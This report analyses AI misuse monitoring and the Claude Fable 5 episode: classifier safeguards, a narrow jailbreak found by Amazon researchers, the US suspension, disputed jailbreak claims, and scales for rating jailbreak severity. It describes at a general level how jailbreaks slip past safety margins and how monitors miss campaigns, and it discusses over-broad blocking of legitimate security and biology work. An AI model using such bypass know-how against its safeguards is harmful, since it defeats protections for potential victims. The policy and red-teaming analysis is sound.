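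But 25 harmful steps may be enough to steal a lot. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that an agent working on a project split across many requests typically does some harm, such as obtaining credentials, several requests before it reaches its final goal. A monitor can therefore stop an attack before it is complete but after some victims have been harmed.

Checking the false alarms would also take a lot of staff time. With a false-alarm rate of 4.30%, a million harmless conversations a day would produce 43,000 flags. At two minutes per flag, a provider would need about 180 people working eight-hour days, compared with about 375 for the standard monitor at the same detection rate. A large provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every attack, and the monitor did worse at 100 to one than at 10 to one. The study concludes that this kind of monitoring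 "helps to catch but does not solve" distributed misuse.

Fast detection will probably matter more as attackers automate more of their work. In other cases from the September report, criminals went from first access to bulk data theft within hours, and from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A monitor that takes two weeks to raise an alarm cannot prevent attacks like these, although it can still protect organisations the attackers have not yet reached.

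### Campaigns that nobody detects

The two cases do not show what share of such campaigns Anthropic catches, because unnoticed campaigns never appear in a report. Anthropic says it chose the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it had found. It also banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but nobody can calculate a detection rate from that number without knowing how many accounts it missed.

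AI developers discover some misuse only because outsiders report it. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, also described in the September report, after a tip from investigators at INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner. Anthropic also sees only what passes through Claude, so the number of confirmed intrusions in each espionage campaign is best treated as a minimum.

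Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the period the report covers, and says the models' safeguards greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. But Fable 5 only came out in June 2026, so attackers had had little time to use it. Anthropic may have found no cases because the safeguards worked, because attackers had not yet tried hard, or because monitoring missed the activity.

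Simulated attacks would provide better evidence. A company could hire testers to run harmless imitations of a campaign through ordinary accounts, without telling the monitoring team, and measure how many the team detects and how quickly. Anthropic's plan to run its offline classifiers on bug bounty testers was a limited version of this. An outside body could also run such tests and publish the results, so that the public would not have to rely only on the company's word.

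## Claude Fable 5: release, suspension and return in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, after learning of a jailbreak, the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model from all customers. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier. Anthropic eventually accepted that researchers had bypassed a safeguard, but it disagreed with the government about how dangerous the bypass was, and the industry had no agreed scale for measuring that danger.

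### One model, two products

Fable 5 belongs to a class of models named after Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first considered too dangerous to release, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). From April 2026 the company gave Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. By early June the programme had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

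On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Glasswing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards. Everyone else got Fable 5, the same underlying model with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers). Anthropic also planned to give selected life scientists a version with the cybersecurity safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones.

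A wide release can help defenders as well as attackers. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability "barely moves the needle" for the industry when only 200 organisations have it. He argued that defenders can work as fast as attackers once everyone can check their own software with it.

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tells the user. Anthropic calls this a far better experience than a refusal. It also means that users lose less when the classifier flags a request by mistake. If an answer from Opus 4.8 is worth 80% as much to a user as one from Fable 5, the user loses a fifth as much from a wrongly diverted request as from a wrongly refused one. Anthropic could then make five times as many such mistakes for the same total loss to users. The fallback helps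 much less when someone needs an ability that Opus 4.8 lacks.

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved such a fallback. Even with a low average, fallbacks can be much more common in a few professions. If security engineers and biologists accounted for 40 of every 1,000 sessions, and all 40 triggered a classifier while no others did, the overall rate would be only 4%.

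### Four categories of cybersecurity request

After the suspension, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known legitimate users |
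| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading security software. Anthropic blocks these techniques anyway because it judges that they help attackers far more than defenders. Security professionals also do much of the high-risk work every day, with permission that a classifier cannot verify.

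Anthropic wants to keep Fable 5 from finding flaws in code that no other widely available model can find, but sees a benefit in letting it find and fix the rest. The border between high-risk and low-risk searches therefore moves as competitors' models improve. It is also hard for a classifier to apply, because a request to check code reads the same whether the code contains an obvious mistake or one that only a top expert would notice.

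These classifiers do not cover some related activities, including fraud without malware, cheating in games and automatically collecting data from websites. Anthropic also publishes Claude's system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and does not try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal them.

In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the cybersecurity safeguards. It also set a much wider safety margin than for any earlier model, which makes some jailbreaks less useful. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, requests become dangerous at 60, and a jailbreak lowers every score by 15 points. If the classifier blocks everything from 50 upwards, the jailbreak unblocks requests that would normally score up to 65, some of them dangerous. Lowering the threshold to 30 would mean the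 jailbreak only unblocks requests that would normally score up to 45, all of them harmless, but it would also block ordinary users' harmless requests between 30 and 50. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 40 points would still let dangerous requests through at either threshold.

### Testing before release

Anthropic reported at launch that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. It also reported that outside red-teaming organisations had found none that worked on long tasks carried out by an AI agent, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

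Another outside partner sent Fable 5 single messages asking for help with planning a cyberattack, writing exploits or evading defences. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. The partner rated Fable 5's safeguards against harmful cybersecurity requests the most robust of any model it had tested.

In one evaluation by Anthropic, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short offensive task, and could start again or go back a few steps whenever a classifier blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. Most of the tasks were simple and did not resemble real attacks. Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of the finished product on more complex and realistic tasks.

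The institute's partial success matters more than the perfect score on single messages. Developers can prepare most easily for publicly known techniques, and real attackers can spread their work over many messages. The institute's testers invent new attacks, and they had made progress in a short time. None of these results showed that the model could resist narrow jailbreaks, and Anthropic had not claimed that it could.

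### Blocked users and a looser biology classifier

The wide margin annoyed many of the people who most wanted to use the model. Security staff complained online that Fable 5 would not do basic defensive work. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes a group of experts who later wrote that the model's safeguards had become "a source of humor in the cyber community on launch day". Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad.

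Biologists lost more access to Fable 5, because Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 instead. It no longer trusted the narrower block it had used on earlier models. In one test, Anthropic's Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. They did better than specialised protein models, even though Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

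On 7 August Anthropic loosened these restrictions. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The team rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked a range of experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples.

Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results and symptoms, help students and support clinicians in more of their work. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional researchers and drug developers could not use it for their main work. These subjects are hard to separate from weapons research. Makers of live vaccines, for example, have to grow the germ they want to protect people against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxins in snake venom.

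Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. It gave no figure for how many dangerous requests the classifier misses, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change weakened protection. The company defended its original choice by saying that the alternative was to withhold the whole model for weeks or months, even from users with no interest in biology.

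### The suspension

Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws in response to requests its safeguards should have blocked. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Their report and a claim by another researcher alarmed the Trump administration, according to CyberScoop.

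Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order was an export control, a legal restriction on foreign access to sensitive technology. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order allowed Americans to keep using the models, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

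Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak to it only verbally, but it believed it had identified and reviewed the report behind the order. The White House reportedly demanded that the company make the safeguards impossible to bypass, which no developer has managed.

On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because officials trusted the organisations using it. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

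Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Anthropic also promised to let government testers examine important new models and their safeguards before release, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It offered staff and computing power for joint research. None of these terms requires a model to be free of weaknesses.

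### What the jailbreak unblocked

During the suspension, Anthropic checked whether other models could reproduce the results in the Amazon report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had reached only into the safety margin and given access to routine defensive work.

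The comparison is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unblocked. Anthropic had described the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed as minor and previously known. A test on known flaws that many models can find cannot show whether the technique would have helped Fable 5 find serious, unknown ones. Anthropic said the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, but it did not publish tests on harder code.

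The exploit code is also hard to classify under Anthropic's scheme, which lists exploit development as high-risk work for the classifiers to block. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who received a copy of outside research on bypassing the safeguards from Anthropic, described the code as scripts for testing patches. Both descriptions can be true, because testing a patch may require running the attack it is meant to stop, and the same script could also work against an unpatched system.

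Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Someone who kept trying could still get an occasional answer, but Anthropic says such answers are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company did not say how many more, so it is hard to judge whether the added protection justifies the disruption to programmers.

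The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards in place before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This judgement is notable because the same department had imposed the export controls, although it was Anthropic that made it public.

### The government's case

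The administration reportedly reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak Fable 5 within days of its release, foreign adversaries could too. A hostile intelligence service can put more people and time into finding jailbreaks than a few researchers, and it would not report what it found.

Officials also had reason to fear what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards. A jailbreak that got past them all would give an attacker something close to Mythos 5, so the size of any reported gap mattered.

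On 12 June outsiders had little means of judging how severe a jailbreak was, because Anthropic had not yet published its four categories and no common severity scale existed. Much of the reassurance came from Anthropic, which stood to lose most from a suspension. Anthropic later wrote that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act", and it began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

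The government's reasoning is weakest where it infers that getting past a safeguard means gaining a dangerous ability. Foreign adversaries could probably have repeated what Amazon's researchers did, but if Anthropic's comparison is right, they could have obtained the same results from Kimi K2.7 without a jailbreak.

### The case against the suspension

Dozens of security experts, including Moussouris, made a similar point in an open letter on 15 June urging the administration to "Free Fable". They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" compared with others that defenders use every day. CyberScoop noted that the order did not cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers similar help with finding and repairing flaws.

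Moussouris, who had given technical advice on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, called the restrictions "heavy handed" and "misguided". In her view, the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders is find a flaw, fix it and test the fix. The signatories had an interest in keeping tools they use at work, but other specialists could check their main claim by giving the same code to other models.

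Anthropic's broader objection was that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a standard that justifies a recall over one such jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". AISI had broken every system it had tested by December 2025, which supports the premise. A less demanding standard would require only that a model have no known universal jailbreak. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 met that standard throughout the dispute.

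A ban on all jailbreaks could also discourage caution. Other models found the same flaws without a jailbreak because their safeguards did not block the request. Fable 5 needed one only because Anthropic had blocked a task it considered probably harmless. The wider a company's safety margin, the more ways people have to get past it without obtaining anything dangerous. Under such a ban, Anthropic could have avoided this violation by allowing the task from the start.

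Anthropic and some of the administration's other critics did not oppose government control of releases in principle. On 10 June, two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that governments should block or reverse the release of models that fall short of high safety standards (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a similar power over models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but warns against making it too broad.

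Anthropic objected to how the government had used its power. It wanted the law to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, agreed that some models might warrant export restrictions, but said such decisions needed clear rules and consistent standards. He also questioned whether the administration's hostility towards Anthropic had influenced this decision.

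### Stopping one attacker or withdrawing a whole model

When Anthropic discovered the espionage campaigns that used Claude, it banned the attackers' accounts, and other customers kept their access. The June order took Fable 5 away from what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of people, although the company knew of no harm from a jailbreak of the model.

A ban affects only attackers whom the company has identified. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic detected the attackers within two weeks, then banned accounts over the next ten days as it identified them. Withdrawing a model immediately stops unidentified attackers from using it too, but they can still use other models with the same abilities, and defenders also lose access. Withdrawal therefore makes most sense when a model offers attackers something they cannot get elsewhere and the developer cannot fix the weakness quickly.

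A government may have to decide before it knows whether those conditions hold. Let p be the chance that a jailbreak unblocks something seriously dangerous, H the harm that attackers would then do before a repair, and C the harm caused by switching off the model. On this simple reckoning, a suspension is justified if

p × H > C.

In June, p was hardest to estimate on the first day. It should have fallen as CAISI and outside experts examined the evidence, while C rose each day that users went without the model. A suspension of a few days was therefore easier to justify than one of nearly three weeks.

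C also depends on how much a government switches off. Anthropic could have tried to send every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8, as it already did with most biology requests, and kept Fable 5 available for everything else. That would still have relied on a classifier to recognise the requests, and officials had just learned that someone could get past one. But the new classifier that allowed Fable 5 to return relies on the same principle.

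Some of the harm lasted beyond 1 July. Andrew Bloster of the software security company Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders around the world had become wary of depending on AI services that could disappear from the market after launch. Mike Britton of Abnormal AI, another security company, thought a controlled release to vetted US organisations was the right approach, at least for Mythos 5.

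### Claims of broader jailbreaks

The Amazon report described a narrow jailbreak, but others said they had gone further. Within days of the launch, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained forbidden material on cybersecurity and chemistry, and published what he said was Fable 5's system prompt. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of his examples had not come from Fable 5 and that others contained general information from public sources, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that anyone had got past its strongest safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

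The security expert Bruce Schneier took the opposite view in a blog post, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), writing that the restriction meant to keep the model from creating cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". The disagreement is partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something dangerous. By the end of June, Anthropic's own account of Fable 5 included "minor" jailbreaks that unblock only harmless answers, which would not have met that definition.

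Jailbreak claims about Fable 5 are harder to check because Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers catch, so a screenshot of a suspicious answer does not prove which model wrote it. Even a genuine answer from Fable 5 shows little about how broadly a jailbreak works until someone applies the same technique to other tasks. Anthropic can look for the original exchange in the data it keeps for 30 days, but outsiders have to reproduce the result.

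In July 2026, after Fable 5 had returned, someone claimed to have found a broader jailbreak. The model was still on sale on 7 August, when Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards. In September, Anthropic reported no malicious cyber activity on its Fable models. That does not disprove the July claim, because someone can find a jailbreak without using it in an attack.

### The pause on new releases in November 2026

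Anthropic continued to release models in the autumn, including Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Three weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI development needed to slow down enough for developers to manage it safely. He announced that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that guard against misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the company's finding that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

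Besides the pause on releases, the same essay describes a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Amodei called the training delay proactive and said no security or safety risk had caused it. The pause on releases, however, responds to a specific shortcoming that Anthropic had found in its safeguards.

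Critics doubted how much the company was giving up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that Fable 5.2 had come out ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading, so the products that would earn money that quarter had already been released. It also objected that outsiders could not verify the training delay and that Anthropic alone would decide when to end it. The pause on releases is easier to observe because customers can see whether a new model is on sale, but not whether the classifiers have reached the required standard. Outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic, with access similar to an employee's, may be able to check the classifiers.

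Anthropic released Fable 5 in June before it had precise enough classifiers, and so blocked many harmless requests. In November it chose to wait, even though Amodei described the delays as costly.

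## The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale: judging how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale because there was no common measure of a jailbreak's severity during the Fable 5 dispute. It published the draft in early July 2026 and, according to Quartz (2026), was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical).

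### The four axes

The level depends on the jailbreak's scores for four characteristics, which Anthropic calls axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what the technique gives an attacker, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon it could cause harm.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing that attackers lack already (0) | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused (4) |
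| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single software flaw (0) | Many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | The user needs great skill with language models and does much of the work | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret (0) | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be (full score) |

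Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 200 possible flaws in a program, of which 10 are real, and an expert needs an hour to check each one. Finding each real flaw then takes an average of 20 hours of expert time. If the model had listed only 12 possible flaws, including the same 10, it would take 1.2 hours. With the longer list, the attacker still needs much of the expert judgement that the model was supposed to replace.

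Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different kinds of expertise. A jailbreak has a high capability gain if its answers help people who are already skilled at hacking, and it is easy to weaponize if using it takes little skill with language models. A technique that needs elaborate prompting but finds flaws no other tool can find would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. The scores would be reversed for a prompt that anyone can paste in but that produces only textbook material.

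### Combining the scores

If the capability gain is zero, scoring ends and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. Otherwise, the rater adds the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level.

Anthropic describes the levels as logarithmic in spirit, with each several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 5³, or 125, times as serious as a CJS-1. Adding up the axes fits this idea, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities:

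log(a × b × c × d) = log a + log b + log c + log d.

A technique that is twice as broad and twice as easy to use would therefore count as about four times as dangerous. But the scores are rough judgements, and nobody has shown that a point on one axis represents the same increase in danger as a point on another.

Adding the scores together can also rank jailbreaks oddly. Suppose every axis runs up to 4, as capability gain does. A secret technique that exposes one catastrophic flaw might score 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability, a total of 5. A public trick that helps slightly with many kinds of attack might score 1, 4, 4 and 4, a total of 13. Most security teams would want to deal with the catastrophic flaw first.

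In such cases, Anthropic lets raters use their judgement to raise the provisional level. They can do so if a single output is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as a new, critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. They can also do so if the developer cannot fix the weakness soon, or if combining the jailbreak with other known ones makes it materially worse.

Raters may not use their judgement to lower the level. This stops a company from explaining away an unwelcome result after calculating it, but the company can still choose low scores to begin with. The rule about zero capability gain also fits poorly with combined jailbreaks. A jailbreak that adds no capability by itself might still supply a missing step in a serious attack, but, read literally, the rule ends the scoring before anyone considers the combination.

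### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component that a vast number of Java programs use, to illustrate why timing matters. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

In Anthropic's hypothetical example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to identify Log4Shell. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw in December 2021, so a jailbreak at that time would rate as severe. Essentially the same output would rate CJS-0 today, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak adds no capability.

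A rating should include the date it was made, because capability gain tends to fall as other tools improve, while discoverability can rise suddenly if somebody publishes a secret technique.

### Rating the Amazon finding

The same rules allow a rough rating of the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers reported in June. The rating below is an illustration based on public descriptions, and neither Anthropic nor Amazon produced it.

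Anthropic found during the suspension that other models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. On that evidence, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Techzine similarly judged the jailbreak minor at most in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, while acknowledging that it knew little about the specifics.

Four days before the government lifted its restrictions, CNAS (2026), a US think tank, wrote that the jailbreak's exact severity was still contested. It said the researchers had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. Such information can still score zero on the scale if attackers can get it elsewhere, so a higher rating would require evidence that the technique made the model do something other models could not.

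If a test on harder code had produced that evidence, the scores on the other axes would have counted. Breadth would be above zero, because the technique exposed more than one flaw. Ease of weaponization would probably be high, since Techzine reported that a simple change of wording was enough. Discoverability is harder to judge, because Amazon reported the technique privately, which suggests a low score, but its researchers found it within days of the launch, which suggests a high one.

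Raising capability gain from 0 to 1 can therefore change the rating far more than raising it from 1 to 2, because the first step also adds the points from the other three axes. In the Amazon case, the rating depends almost entirely on whether Anthropic chose the right flaws for its comparison.

### When the baseline moves

Capability gain is a sensible basis for deciding whether to repair or withdraw a particular model, but a fall in the gain doesn't always mean the public is safer. In the Log4Shell example, it fell largely because defenders learned about the flaw and built scanners to detect it. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the leading AI developers, likewise predicts that some of today's advanced capabilities will become routine defensive practice. But the gain can also fall because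 attackers have acquired another powerful tool.

The scale measures what one jailbreak adds to the harm attackers can already do, so governments need a separate measure of how dangerous the available tools have become. Suppose attackers using a widely available model break into 100 organisations a year. Jailbreaking a second model of equal ability adds almost no victims, so that jailbreak is rated zero. Then someone publishes the weights of a much stronger model, and the number of victims rises to 1,000 a year. Jailbreaking a guarded model no stronger than the new one is also rated zero, even though the danger has grown tenfold.

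A jailbreak's rating also depends on which other models are used for comparison. If three companies block the same task but attackers can jailbreak all three of their models, each company might rate its own jailbreak zero by pointing to the other two, and none would have a reason to act. Anthropic's definition prevents this if raters apply it strictly, because it counts only tools and information that attackers already have. A rival's model shouldn't count if its safeguards normally block the task and the jailbreak for it is not in circulation.

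Some alternatives need no jailbreak. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, a study for the company Scale AI, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) tested models on 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time, compared with less than 16% for every closed frontier model and less than 1% for the best two. Attackers can therefore use an open model to get many answers that the best-guarded models refuse to give. But these percentages do not measure capability gain, because a prohibited answer can still be useless to an expert.

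A year before the Fable 5 dispute, the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from common practices.

### Who does the scoring

A developer is usually best placed to rate a jailbreak of its own model because it has the original exchanges and can try the technique on many other tasks, with the safeguards on or off. But it also has the most to lose from a high rating, which could lead to bad publicity or, after June 2026, another government order.

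The capability gain is most open to bias because the company chooses the flaws on which it compares its model with others. A fairer test would apply the technique to flaws of varying difficulty, including some that no other model has found. An independent body such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute could choose the flaws and keep them secret until the test.

Outsiders may have the opposite bias and overstate severity. A researcher gains attention from a severe jailbreak, and a rival company may benefit if officials restrict the model because of it. Publishing the four scores and the comparison tests behind them would make either bias easier to spot than publishing the level alone.

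Techzine objected more broadly that Anthropic was trying to write a rulebook for the whole industry. Although Anthropic invited criticism from academics, companies, civil society and governments, it wrote the first draft and stands to benefit from a lenient scale. Most of the partners it named also sell AI models or access to them.

### Comparison with CVSS

Security teams already use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. The main part of the rating, the base score, depends on lasting features of the flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network, whether the attacker needs an account first, and how much damage a successful attack does to the affected system. The Log4Shell flaw received the maximum base score of 10.0 in 2021 and still has it.

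Log4Shell can therefore be a 10 on CVSS while a jailbreak that helps someone find it is a CJS-0. The flaw is as dangerous as ever to an organisation running old, unpatched software, but a model that points it out gives attackers nothing new.

CVSS has a base score and separate adjustments for circumstances that change, such as whether attackers have working exploit code and how important the affected system is to a particular organisation. Anthropic's scale includes the state of the outside world in its main rating and has no axis for an individual customer's circumstances. Those circumstances can matter a great deal, because a jailbroken model with access to a company's databases can do more damage there than one confined to a chat window. According to Business Standard's *Explained*, Microsoft recommends judging an incident's severity by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and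 not by the jailbreak technique alone.

A CVSS rating is also easier to reproduce, because the same inputs always give the same score, while people using Anthropic's scale may disagree about whether to raise the level. A software flaw usually behaves the same way each time, but a language model may refuse a prompt and then answer a slightly altered version. Raters therefore need many trials to find out how reliable a jailbreak is.

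CVSS has also faced the problem of self-interest, since software companies often rate flaws in their own products. The US National Vulnerability Database has published its own scores for many of the same flaws, so users could see where they differed from the companies' scores. Jailbreaks have no equivalent public record. Creating one would be harder, because describing a jailbreak in enough detail for others to check it could also teach attackers how to use it.

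### Reporting jailbreaks in Fable 5

Together with the draft scale, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review. In El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), the Spanish security researcher Chema Alonso wrote that Anthropic uses the scale to measure the impact of these reports. He welcomed this approach because many research papers measure a jailbreak only by how many prompts from a standard list it unblocks. He also noted that OpenAI's bug bounty for ChatGPT still excluded jailbreaks.

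Anthropic's existing bounty seeks universal jailbreaks, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, so a narrow technique like Amazon's would fall outside it. Researchers can report such a technique through the new programme. This matters because developers need outside help to find weaknesses at scale, as AI Frontiers argues.

The discoverability axis could discourage private reporting if Anthropic tied rewards to the CJS level. A technique scores zero on that axis if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, but gets the full score once it is public, so the researcher would earn less for keeping it confidential. Anthropic could avoid this by basing rewards on the other three axes and using discoverability only to decide how urgently to fix the jailbreak.

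A shared scale could also clarify Anthropic's promise to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. Anthropic and the officials could, for example, define "significant" as CJS-2 and above. But officials would need more than the level to decide whether to suspend a model.

### Other ways of rating jailbreaks

Anthropic was not the first to propose a numerical rating. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI systems, had already built the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF), which it modelled partly on CVSS. In 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*, it credits CVSS with giving researchers a common language for deciding which flaws to fix first. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula as

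JEF score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F),

where V is the share of AI companies affected, M the share of models, R the share of subjects on which the technique works, and F the average quality of the prohibited answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works on 3 of 5 companies, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with an average quality of 80%. Its score is 6.95.

This formula is easier to calculate than a CJS level, but it does not account for what attackers could do without the jailbreak. A technique that made every model output harmful information from a public library book would score 10 on JEF and 0 on Anthropic's scale. JEF also covers more subjects, including illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*).

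The research organisation FAR.AI rates whole products instead of individual jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. These estimates can help a government compare developers before an incident, but they don't measure how dangerous a newly reported technique is.

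The closest successor to Anthropic's draft is the Jailbreak Rating Framework, which the Frontier Model Forum released on 10 November 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware called the two documents "strikingly similar", but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the new one.

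The Forum also uses four axes and a moving baseline, but scores each axis from 0 to 3. It treats capability gain and scope as measures of severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery as measures of likelihood. Capability gain limits how far the other scores can move the final rating in either direction, which should make it less likely that a weak but popular jailbreak outranks a catastrophic secret one.

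Some of the Forum's definitions are more concrete than Anthropic's descriptions. A jailbreak gets the top score for scope if it works, without redesign, on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, such as finding flaws and writing malware. This is a much weaker requirement than universality. For capability gain, the top score means the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. For discovery, a score of zero means finding the technique takes privileged access, specialised computing equipment or a great deal of money.

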